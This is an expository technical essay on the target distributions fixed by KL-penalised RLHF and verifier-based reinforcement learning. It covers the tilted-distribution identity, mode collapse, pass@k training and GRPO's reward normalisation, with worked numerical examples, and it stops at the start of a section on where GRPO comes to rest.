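# What reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes about the reward function, and the target distributions that follow

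## How a reward and a KL penalty fix a target distribution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and it is now one of several stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a model's output before and after this training. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the raw version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, executive orders and other fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which went through RLHF and related training, answers in two sentences.

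A user sends a prompt, and a language model returns a response. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible response and answers by drawing one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy, written π, is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over complete responses.

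Lambert divides the pipeline into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human comparisons between responses and fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a number. Third, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. The training objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the language model from the start of the third step. One reason for the penalty is that the reward is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising a proxy hard tends to produce bad results.

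In the last step, the reward and the KL penalty together determine a single distribution over responses, called the target distribution. Training would reach it with unlimited model capacity and perfect optimisation. The target doesn't depend on the choice of training algorithm. Whether it is worth reaching depends on what the reward numbers mean.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the least likely response has the highest reward.

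### The objective and its maximum

For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref).

The first term is the average reward r(y) of responses y drawn from the policy. The second is a positive number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between policy and reference,

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

In words: draw responses from the policy, take the log of how much more likely each one is under the policy than under the reference, and average. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. (Logarithms are natural throughout.)

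At β = 1, the untrained model gets an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so J = 0.70. A model that always gives the best answer, C, gets a reward of 2 but a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, so its J is 0.39, lower than the untrained model's. The optimum lies between these two, and we can find it with a few lines of algebra.

Put both terms under one sum:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

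Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

This is nearly a KL divergence. The trouble is that the terms in square brackets do not sum to one. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

p(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now write Z p(y) in place of the square brackets. The factor Z comes out of the sum as a constant, because the policy's probabilities add up to one, and what remains is

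J(π) = β (log Z − KL(π, p)).

The distribution p is the tilted distribution: the reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026) proves the identity in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* for any β above zero and any reward with an upper bound. Because Z does not depend on the policy and a KL divergence is never negative, J reaches its maximum, β log Z, only at π = p. Fan (2026) derives the same formula in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. With many prompts, the same argument applies to each one separately, and each has its own Z. Tomihari and Sato (2026) write the identity in this per-prompt form for one particular choice of reward in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*.

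In the example at β = 1, the three products are 0.5, 0.3e ≈ 0.82 and 0.2e² ≈ 1.48. They sum to Z ≈ 2.79, which gives a target of (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). The always-C policy has a divergence from the target of log(1/0.53) ≈ 0.64. Subtracting this from log Z ≈ 1.03 gives the 0.39 found above, as the identity requires. At β = 0.5 the target is (0.04, 0.16, 0.80). At β = 0.1 it gives C more than 99.99% of the probability, and for very large β it is close to the reference.

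Dymetman also concludes that, because the identity holds for every policy, a policy with a higher J always has a smaller KL(π, p). Maximising the penalised reward over the distributions that a given network can represent is therefore equivalent to finding the one with the smallest KL(π, p).

### The Bayesian reading

Without the KL penalty (β = 0), the objective is just the average reward, and there is no such distribution to match. The best policy in the example is then (0, 0, 1), because any probability on A or B lowers the average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and they distinguish it from poor exploration and from a faulty reward. Exploring every possible response would not help, because the optimum itself is degenerate. A perfect reward would not help either, because even if C is the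 best response, a model that can write only C is a poor language model.

Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation or summarisation, where a single best output might seem sufficient, because it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and because the single most likely output is often of poor quality. If several responses tie for the highest reward, Dymetman notes, every distribution over them has the same average reward, so the unpenalised objective doesn't determine which distribution to choose. Adding a vanishingly small KL penalty does. With rewards of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, the result is the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on the response being correct.

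The tilted distribution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood and p as the posterior. Korbak and colleagues make this literal in an appendix by defining a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability exp(r(y)) given response y. Conditioning on "yes" gives the β = 1 target. Probabilities cannot exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or less. Subtracting 2 from each reward in the example gives rewards of −2, −1 and 0, and likelihoods of 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Multiplying these by the prior gives 0.068, 0.110 and 0.200, and dividing by their sum of 0.378 gives (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) again. Maximising J is then a case of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by the nearest distribution in some family. With the shifted rewards, J is a lower bound on log 0.378, and the gap equals KL(π, p).

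This interpretation separates the question of which distribution the model should have from the question of how to approximate it. Reinforcement learning combines the two. Either can go wrong without the other, so a training run may closely approximate a badly chosen target or fail to approximate a good one.

It is less clear how literally to take the word "Bayesian". The factor exp(r(y)/β) is a likelihood only by stipulation, since nobody observes an event with that probability. Fan more cautiously calls it a pseudo-likelihood in a generalised Bayes update. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little guidance on settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why average reward in earlier RLHF experiments grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference. They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this problem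 altogether. Their evidence is that reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence term, while methods that minimise a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning get comparable results. That seems a fair argument for crediting the results to divergence minimisation rather than reinforcement learning, but the algebra doesn't depend on it.

### Shifting, scaling and bending the reward

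The quickest way to see which features of the reward matter is to compare two responses under the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the log of their probability ratio, in which Z cancels:

log(p(y₁)/p(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

For C against B at β = 1 this is log(0.2/0.3) + 1 ≈ 0.59, so C is 1.8 times as likely as B.

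Only differences in reward appear on the right-hand side. Adding 10 to every reward for this prompt makes them 10, 11 and 12 but leaves the target at (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), because J rises by 10 for every policy. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since each prompt has its own target.

The target depends on reward and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling the rewards to 0, 2 and 4 at β = 1 has the same effect as halving β, and the result is (0.04, 0.16, 0.80). A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. If two responses are equally likely under the reference, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other under the target, so even a policy that matches the target exactly loses variety.

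The same formula gives the β at which two responses are equally likely. For B and C, this is β = 1/log(0.3/0.2) ≈ 2.47. Above that value, the target favours B, which is more likely under the reference model. Below it, the target favours C. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a toy simulation with two high-reward regions, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The formula gives a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policies switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

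Squaring the rewards gives 0, 1 and 4, which keeps the responses in the same order. This would change nothing without a penalty, but with one, the β = 1 target moves from (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) to (0.04, 0.07, 0.89), because the reward gap between B and C grows from 1 to 3. Anyone who trains on a penalised reward is therefore relying on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order, even if they don't intend to.

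People who compare responses supply no sizes, only choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that the probability of a person choosing y₁ over y₂ is the logistic function of their difference in reward,

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))).

In the example, people would choose C over B 73% of the time and C over A 88% of the time. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither these percentages nor the target, so it doesn't matter that comparisons can't reveal the constant. Rescaling the rewards does change the percentages. With doubled rewards, people would choose C over B 88% of the time, and with squared rewards, 95%. So if the Bradley–Terry assumption is true, enough comparisons determine the gaps between rewards, and therefore the target for any β. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method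 that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same assumption.

On this account, the scale of the reward comes from how lopsided people's choices are. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of only 68% and 72% in two early RLHF projects. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled choices gives the same small difference in reward whether each annotator wavers between two responses or the annotators firmly disagree with one another.

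### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(π, p), with the policy first, is the reverse KL, and the identity above shows that RLHF minimises it. KL(p, π), with the target first, is the forward KL.

Suppose the target has two equally good answers with probability 0.5 each, and the policy gives the first one probability w and the second 1 − w. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, derive exact formulas for the forward and reverse KL when the target has two separate peaks. At w = 0.01, these give a forward KL of 1.61 and a reverse KL of 0.64. As w shrinks towards zero, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL approaches log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the policy instead puts probability where the target has none, the reverse KL is infinite and the forward KL may be modest.

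This is why reverse KL is commonly called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. The labels are easy to overstate. In the two-answer case, both divergences have their minimum at w = 0.5, and collapse onto one answer gives a reverse KL penalty of 0.69. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, nevertheless describes reverse KL as allowing collapse onto one mode with no penalty at all.

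The labels fit best when the model is too simple for its target. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) gives the textbook example of fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Forward KL gives one wide curve centred at the overall mean, which can fall in the valley between the peaks. Reverse KL has a separate local optimum on each peak, so the fitted curve ends up on one and ignores the other. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that, with a flexible model, either divergence leads to the target if the optimisation succeeds. They therefore attribute much of the lost variety in trained language models to the target. Dymetman attributes more of it to approximation, because he thinks the network typically cannot represent the target distribution. Both causes can contribute in the same training run.

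Reversing the KL penalty is different from reversing the divergence to the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with KL(π_ref, π) as the penalty, the optimum changes from the tilted distribution to β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ is above the highest reward and is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. For the example at β = 1, Λ is about 2.35 and the target is (0.21, 0.22, 0.57). Compared with the tilted distribution, C has gained probability and B has lost it, which one would not expect from the term "mass-covering".

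Minimising the forward KL to the tilted distribution itself requires supervised training on samples from it. Fan shows that samples from the reference model also work if each is weighted in proportion to exp(r(y)/β). At β = 1, one sample of C then has the same weight as 7.4 samples of A.

### Realisability and coverage

A target distribution is useful only if training can find it, which requires realisability, the assumption that the class of models being fitted contains the right answer. First, the reward network must be able to express the true reward. If it could respond only to length, and A, B and C were equally long, no number of comparisons would recover their rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Second, the policy network must be able to express the target. When it cannot, the direction of the KL divergence determines which compromise training reaches, as in the bell curve example.

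Coverage is how well the responses in the training data represent those that the target, or the trained policy, would produce. The example becomes an extreme case of poor coverage if we add a response D with a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 20. At β = 1, the target gives D about 99.4% of the probability, but a set of 10,000 responses drawn from the reference model has only about a 1% chance of containing D. The formula is still correct, but the data contain almost no information about the distribution it describes, so relying on that distribution means relying on the reward of 20 being accurate.

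Fan's minimal version of the condition requires the reference to give some probability to anything the policy can produce. D meets this requirement, so the condition is too weak in practice. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models, methods that use the same kind of learning signal made nearly identical updates when support was good and diverged when it degraded.

### From exact rewards to no reward

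We have to assume how much of a reward function to trust, and weaker assumptions leave more of the target distribution undetermined. The table shows the main possibilities for the three-response example at β = 1.

| What one assumes | What one knows about A, B and C | What follows for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | Rewards are 0, 1 and 2 | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) |
| Values known up to a shift | B is 1 above A, and C is 1 above B | The same |
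| Values with error | 0, 1 and 2, each give or take 0.5 | C has between 0.29 and 0.75 |
| Order only | C is better than B, and B than A | C has somewhere between 0.2 and 1 |
| Comparisons without a reward | Most people choose C over B, B over A, and A over C | No reward fits, so there is nothing to tilt by |
| A target distribution alone | Someone states the probabilities directly | The stated distribution |

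Nothing is lost between the first row and the second, which is why the Bradley–Terry model is such a convenient assumption. With an error of half a unit in the reward, C can be anywhere from the clear favourite to less likely than B. If we know only the order of the rewards, we can guarantee only that C does not fall below its reference probability. In the fifth row, the majority preferences form a cycle, so any rule for choosing a policy has to work from the comparisons themselves.

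The last row starts from a target distribution rather than a reward. Korbak (2024) argues in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching and that distribution matching is strictly more general. The tilted formula can also be solved for the reward. For any target p with the same support as the reference, the reward β log(p(y)/π_ref(y)) produces p. For (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) at β = 1, the rewards are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the original rewards 0, 1 and 2 minus log Z.

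## Exact binary rewards from a verifier

For mathematics problems with a known answer, or programming tasks with a test suite, developers don't need human comparisons. Instead, a program called a verifier returns 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it has become a standard way to improve reasoning in language models. The dominant algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also rescales the rewards within each group of responses. Because that rescaling changes the target, the analysis here starts with the plain penalised objective J.

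Suppose the verifier never makes a mistake, which is as strict an assumption as one can make about a reward. In the running example, let A be incorrect and B and C correct, so their rewards are 0, 1 and 1. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it answers correctly half the time.

### What a perfect verifier leaves open

Always answering B gives an average reward of 1, and so does every mixture of B and C. Knowing exactly which answers are correct therefore fixes the probability of A at zero but doesn't determine how to divide the remaining probability between B and C.

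A very small KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model, p*. To see why, write s for the reference model's success rate (0.5 here). For a correct response, the reference probability is s times the filtered probability. Any distribution q over correct responses alone therefore satisfies

KL(q, π_ref) = KL(q, p*) + log(1/s).

The penalty is the divergence from the filtered model plus a constant, so the filtered model has the smallest penalty. In the example, p* is (0, 0.6, 0.4), and its penalty before multiplication by β is log 2 ≈ 0.69, compared with 1.20 for always answering B and 1.61 for always answering C.

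As β shrinks, accuracy increasingly outweighs the penalty, until the best policy is fully correct and the penalty only affects which fully correct policy is best. But the filtered model's advantage in J also becomes very small, as Dymetman points out. At β = 0.01, J is 0.993 for the filtered model and 0.988 for the policy that always answers B. At β = 0.001, the gap is 0.0005. A training run that estimates average reward from a limited number of samples could easily miss a difference that small.

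### From β to a share of correct answers

With rewards of 0 and 1, the tilted distribution multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by exp(1/β), leaves the incorrect ones alone, and rescales. The share of correct answers under the target, which Dymetman calls μ, is then

μ = s exp(1/β) / (1 − s + s exp(1/β)).

It is easier to think in odds, meaning the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of an incorrect one. Training to the target multiplies the odds by exp(1/β). Solving for β gives

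1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(s/(1 − s)).

For 90% of answers to be correct in the example, the odds of a correct answer must rise from 1 to 9, so 1/β = log 9 ≈ 2.20 and β ≈ 0.455. The target distribution is then (0.10, 0.54, 0.36), with B and C still in the ratio 3 to 2.

The same β leads to quite different accuracy with a different base model. Dymetman calculates the β needed to reach 90% accuracy from a weak, a moderate and a strong base model. The last column uses the same formula to give the accuracy each model reaches when β is fixed at 0.455.

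| Base model | Success rate before training | β for a 90% target | Share correct at β = 0.455 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.23 | 50% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.455 | 90% |
| Strong | 0.9 | Infinite | 99% |

The infinite entry means that a model already at 90% should not change. Dymetman advises choosing μ, which is easy to interpret, then estimating s from a batch of samples and calculating β. He compares whole models, but success rates also differ between prompts, so a developer who uses one β for all prompts implicitly sets a different accuracy target for each.

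There is also a formula for the KL divergence that the target pays:

μ log(μ/s) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − s)).

The target has the lowest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution with the same accuracy. In the example, going from 50% to 90% correct adds 0.37 to the divergence, and going from 90% to 100% adds another 0.33. The total of 0.69 is log(1/s), the maximum divergence for the target, where s is the base model's success rate. For a success rate of 0.1, the maximum is 2.30.

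### Why reverse KL cannot aim at the filtered model

Minimising KL(π, p*) directly, without β, fails for any ordinary language model, even if the filtered model is what a small β selects. The network's last step, the softmax function, gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so the model can produce any finite response, including wrong ones. The filtered model gives wrong responses a probability of exactly zero, so the reverse KL is infinite.

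The tilted distribution has the same problem however small β is. At β = 0.455 in the example, it still gives A a probability of 0.10, so its reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite. The two distributions are close by other measures. Their total variation distance, the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one into the other, is 0.10, and the forward KL, KL(p*, p), is log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11. Dymetman proves that both go to zero as β does, while the reverse KL stays infinite.

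An infinite objective can't rank policies, since a policy that is wrong once in a million responses scores the same as one that is always wrong. Ordinary training avoids this because its target gives every response some probability at any positive β. Methods that use the filtered model itself as the target need another divergence, such as forward KL.

### When the network cannot represent the target

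The analysis so far concerns the ideal optimum, and a network may not be able to represent the filtered model. Language models write one token at a time, so to sample from the filtered model, a network would have to multiply the reference probability of each next token by the factor by which that token changes the chance of finishing correctly. For a long proof, this means computing at every step how likely each continuation is to succeed, which isn't necessary for memorising one correct answer.

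At small β, J is highest for the most accurate policy the network can represent. Dymetman illustrates this with five responses, three of them correct. One candidate policy is 93% correct and has a total variation distance of 0.07 from the filtered model. Another is 98% correct but puts 88% of its probability on a single response, and its distance is 0.54. The concentrated policy's KL divergence is 0.78 higher and its accuracy is 0.05 higher, so it has the higher J once β falls below about 0.064.

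Dymetman then trains a very small model. Its responses are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which gives 27 possible sequences. The verifier accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The reference model is correct about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, so it picks the last token without access to the first. He maximises J by gradient ascent, calculating every probability exactly.

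| 1/β | Where the trained policy puts its probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 37% on (0,0,0), the rest over about 18 other sequences |
| 5 | 63% on (0,0,0), 20% on (1,1,1), 14% on (2,2,2) |
| 10 | 97% on (0,0,0) |
| 100 | 99.6% on (0,0,0) |

At 1/β = 5, three sequences hold 97% of the probability, and when 1/β is 10 or more, one sequence holds nearly all of it. The total variation distance from the filtered model ends at about 0.67, although there is a bigram policy within about 0.37 of that model. The pattern was the same with eight random reference models.

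The bigram policy closest to the filtered model in forward KL is correct only 39% of the time, hardly better than the reference model. Someone who wants correct answers might reasonably prefer the collapsed policy, even though it is further from the filtered model by this measure.

The bigram restriction also explains only part of the collapse. A bigram policy that is always correct must use a single pair of matching outer tokens for each middle token, so it can produce at most three different sequences. Near-perfect accuracy in this family therefore requires the fall from nine sequences to three, but not the further fall from three to one. A bigram model can represent (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (2,2,2) in the reference model's proportions. That policy is also always correct and has a smaller KL divergence from the reference than (0,0,0) alone, so it has the higher J at small β, but gradient ascent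 failed to find it.

Dymetman reports that when he removes the restriction, so that the policy can represent the filtered model exactly, it still collapses at small β if training starts from the reference model. Starting instead from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduces the collapse. These are all toy results from a single-author preprint, and we can't tell from a model with 21 parameters how strong either effect is in a large network.

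### Is the target itself to blame?

GX-Chen and colleagues look for the cause in the target. When two responses have the same reward, the reward term drops out of the log ratio between them, and

p(B)/p(C) = π_ref(B)/π_ref(C)

at every β. Lowering β moves probability from A to the correct answers, but it never helps C catch up with B. In their simulation, one of two equally good regions starts out 15 times as likely as the other and is still 15 times as likely after training. The abstract of the version accepted at ICLR 2026 puts the conclusion strongly: according to GX-Chen and colleagues, "the objective itself by construction induces diversity collapse", whichever algorithm does the optimising.

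When rewards are equal, "collapse" seems too strong a word, because the target keeps all the variety among correct answers that the reference model had. If the reference model gives B and C probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the target favors B by only 3 to 2. If it gives them 0.499 and 0.001, the target is lopsided, but the reference model was just as lopsided before training. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if all high-reward responses have high probability, so a lopsided reference model is enough to make the target fail their standard.

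Their experiment with a language model suggests that the target doesn't fully explain why runs settle on one answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. In most of them it was 1, which the base model already favoured. But the target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the runs that ended on 2 missed it.

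GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), that still changes the target. MARA picks the correct response with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z, and gives every other correct response y a bonus of β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)). In the example at β = 0.455, B is the anchor and the reward for C rises from 1 to 1.18. This makes B and C equally likely, and the target becomes (0.08, 0.46, 0.46).

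With MARA, many runs on the 1-or-2 task produced both numbers about equally often and still got the format right. MARA doesn't pull the policy towards its target any harder than ordinary training does, because β multiplies the bonus as well as the penalty. Its success is therefore some evidence that a balanced target is easier to maintain than a lopsided one. The results were more mixed on open-ended questions, where GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model instead of a verifier. Qwen3-1.7B gave 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer with MARA, compared with 4.0 for the base model and 3.9 to 4.0 for two standard algorithms, but its answers still scored below the base model's on a measure of diversity in meaning.

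Most evidence on diversity under verifiers uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Dymetman cites three studies in which training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes below the base model's. This can happen if training makes the model succeed more often on some prompts but almost never on others. For example, a model might start with a success rate of 0.3 on each of ten prompts. If training raises the rate to 1 on six of them and lowers it to 0 on the other four, average pass@1 rises from 0.3 to 0.6, while pass@16 falls from 0.997 to 0.6.

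The target can't cause such a fall. Tilting by a correct 0/1 reward multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β) on every prompt, so no prompt's success rate falls and pass@k rises for every k. If a model trained with the KL penalty drops below its base model, it has either failed to reach its target on the training prompts or generalised badly to new ones. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) cites work showing that variety shrinks even on problems the model has not yet solved, which is a further sign that the target isn't the cause. If every response to a prompt gets 0, the target for that prompt is the reference model, so the loss of variety must come from updates on other prompts.

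Some recent training recipes leave out the KL penalty, so they have no unique target and the result depends on the learning rule. Suppose the policy consists of three adjustable scores, one per response, which a softmax function turns into probabilities, and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. The score of a correct response rises at a rate proportional to its current probability, so B's lead over C grows because B started ahead. By the time 99% of answers are correct, the policy is (0.01, 0.82, 0.17). B began 1.5 times as likely as C and is now 4.8 times as likely, and with more training C's share goes to zero. This happens without noise and without any limit on what the policy can represent. A KL penalty would pull the ratio back towards 1.5, but with a force proportional to β.

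*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the expected-return objective itself, and treats the KL penalty as a way to offset this that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that rare successes get larger rewards. But when B and C have exactly equal rewards, every mixture of the two has the same average reward. The pressure toward collapse in the three-score example comes from using gradient ascent on that objective with a softmax, and a different update rule could keep the ratio of B to C unchanged.

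Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report a more damaging kind of collapse, in which accuracy itself drops abruptly late in training. They saw it in two model families and with five recipes, two of which included a divergence penalty. They define a strategy as a set of responses that training tends to strengthen or weaken together, and argue that RLVR concentrates probability on one strategy until too few remain to solve varied problems. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't always prevent this, because the optimum puts nearly all the probability on the best strategy if its reward exceeds the second best's by enough, relative to β.

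That theorem is compatible with the filtered model, which keeps every correct response, because the two differ in what the policy can choose. Suppose two strategies are equally likely under the reference model and succeed 80% and 40% of the time. The filtered model discards each strategy's failures, which leaves the strategies with two-thirds and one-third of the probability. Now suppose the policy can choose a strategy but can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed. If each strategy's reward is its success rate, then at β = 0.1 the tilted distribution makes the better strategy exp(4) ≈ 55 times as likely as the other. A real language model is probably somewhere in between, so the same verifier and β can favour variety or concentration, depending on how well the model can recognise its own mistakes.

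The target distribution explains why training that rewards all correct answers equally doesn't promote rare ones, but not why they disappear or why a trained model should do worse than its base model over many attempts. The limits of the network and the path of the optimisation are, on balance, better explanations for those two effects.

### Training for one success in k attempts

If pass@k falls, an obvious response is to train for it. Matrenok and colleagues keep the KL penalty and replace the average reward with pass@k. For a prompt with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a small increase in p raises it by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k = 4, this multiplier is close to 4 when the model almost always fails. It is close to 0 when the model almost always succeeds, because at least one of the other three attempts would probably have succeeded anyway.

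The optimum is again a tilted distribution. It is exactly the one that ordinary training would have if β for that prompt were

β_eff = β / (k(1 − p̂)^(k−1)),

where p̂ is the success rate at the optimum. A hard prompt gets a smaller β and an easy prompt a larger one. Because p̂ appears in its own formula, it has to be found by solving an equation. Putting β_eff into the earlier relation between β and accuracy gives

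k(1 − p̂)^(k−1) = β [log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) − log(s/(1 − s))].

As p̂ rises, the left side falls and the right side rises, so the equation has exactly one solution for any s strictly between 0 and 1. The table gives the solutions for an easy prompt and a hard prompt at β = 0.455.

| Prompt | Success rate before training | Target for pass@1 | Target for pass@4 | β_eff for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 2.06 |
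| Hard | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Pass@1 falls far more on the easy prompt than it rises on the hard one. Averaged over the two, pass@1 falls from 0.61 to 0.49, while pass@4 rises only from 0.89 to 0.90. But the policy has to move less overall, since the KL divergence summed over the two prompts falls from 0.74 to 0.48. The easy prompt's contribution drops from 0.37 to 0.03, while the hard prompt's rises from 0.37 to 0.45.

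For k = 4, the multiplier exceeds 1 only when the final success rate is below about 0.37. At β = 0.455, this happens for prompts with a starting success rate under about 6%, and training pushes less on every easier prompt than ordinary training does. At β = 0.1, the cut-off is around 3 in 100,000. So at small β, training for pass@4 differs from ordinary training almost entirely by pushing less on problems the model can already solve sometimes.

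Optimizing pass@k doesn't balance the correct answers to a single prompt either. For the running example, which is the easy prompt in the table, the pass@4 target is (0.38, 0.37, 0.25), with B and C still in a 3 to 2 ratio. Pass@k measures whether at least one of k attempts is correct, so a policy that always answers B gets a perfect score at every k.

Matrenok and colleagues extend the result to graded rewards, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes. The objective is then max@k, the expected best reward among k samples. A small improvement to one response raises the maximum only if the other k − 1 samples are all worse, so each step up the reward scale is weighted by the probability that they are. The correction now depends on the response as well as the prompt, so a prompt-specific β can't reproduce it exactly, but a transformed reward can. With the original rewards of 0, 1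 and 2, β = 1 and k = 2, the target moves from (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) to about (0.26, 0.26, 0.48). A keeps more probability because a second attempt can make up for a bad first one.

Their training method, @k Adaptive Pressure for Policy Optimization (KAPPO), applies this with existing algorithms. Before training, it samples a fixed set of responses to each prompt from the reference model, estimates s, and solves the equation for p̂. It then trains with either β_eff or the equivalent rescaled reward. Training doesn't require k new samples per prompt.

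Matrenok and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B on the MATH dataset and tested them on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which is much harder than MATH and more recent than both models. The gains from ordinary training shrank as the number of attempts at test time grew. Training with k = 2 or 4 usually gained less than ordinary training on a single attempt but did better with many attempts. They found the same pattern with a version of DPO, and on programming problems, where they replaced each reward with its rank among the reference model's responses. On the programming problems, the pattern also held for GRPO without a KL penalty, which their theory doesn't cover.

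They also compared KAPPO with PKPO, an algorithm built for pass@k that needs at least k fresh responses per prompt. On the hardest MATH validation problems, the two were within half a percentage point of each other when the number of attempts matched the k used in training. For OLMo at k = 4, pass@4 was 84.4% with KAPPO and 83.9% with PKPO, up from 63.2% before training. KAPPO generated 128,000 responses during training and PKPO 512,000. The similar scores support the claim that a prompt-dependent β is enough to reproduce pass@k training. The evidence that k works as a fine control is weaker, because Qwen trained with k = 4 reached a pass@16 of 88.3% on the same problems, slightly below the 89.4% it reached with k = 2.

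The estimate of s is least reliable on the hardest prompts, the ones the method is meant to help. Matrenok and colleagues use 30 reference responses per prompt. If the true success rate is 1%, there is a 74% chance that all 30 are wrong. In that case, KAPPO assigns the largest possible multiplier, 4 for k = 4, although the correct value at β = 0.1 is about 0.46. More reference samples would reduce the error, but calibration before training would take longer.

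## How GRPO's normalisation changes the target

Two training methods can have different target distributions even when they use the same perfectly accurate reward and the same β. GRPO divides rewards by a number that depends on the current policy, and its penalty acts differently from the one in the objective J used earlier. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the target distribution that results.

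### One update, step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a form of PPO, an earlier reinforcement-learning algorithm, that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

In each update, the current policy, now called π_old, writes a group of G responses to a prompt, and the verifier scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get each response's advantage. It then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. The objective also subtracts β times an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy.

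Suppose four responses get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, where 1 means correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73 and each incorrect one has −0.58. Rewards of 100, 0, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages. With two correct responses out of four, the advantages are 1 for each correct response and −1 for each incorrect one. If all four responses get the same reward, GRPO sets every advantage to zero, and the group adds nothing to the reward term of the gradient.

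### Where GRPO comes to rest

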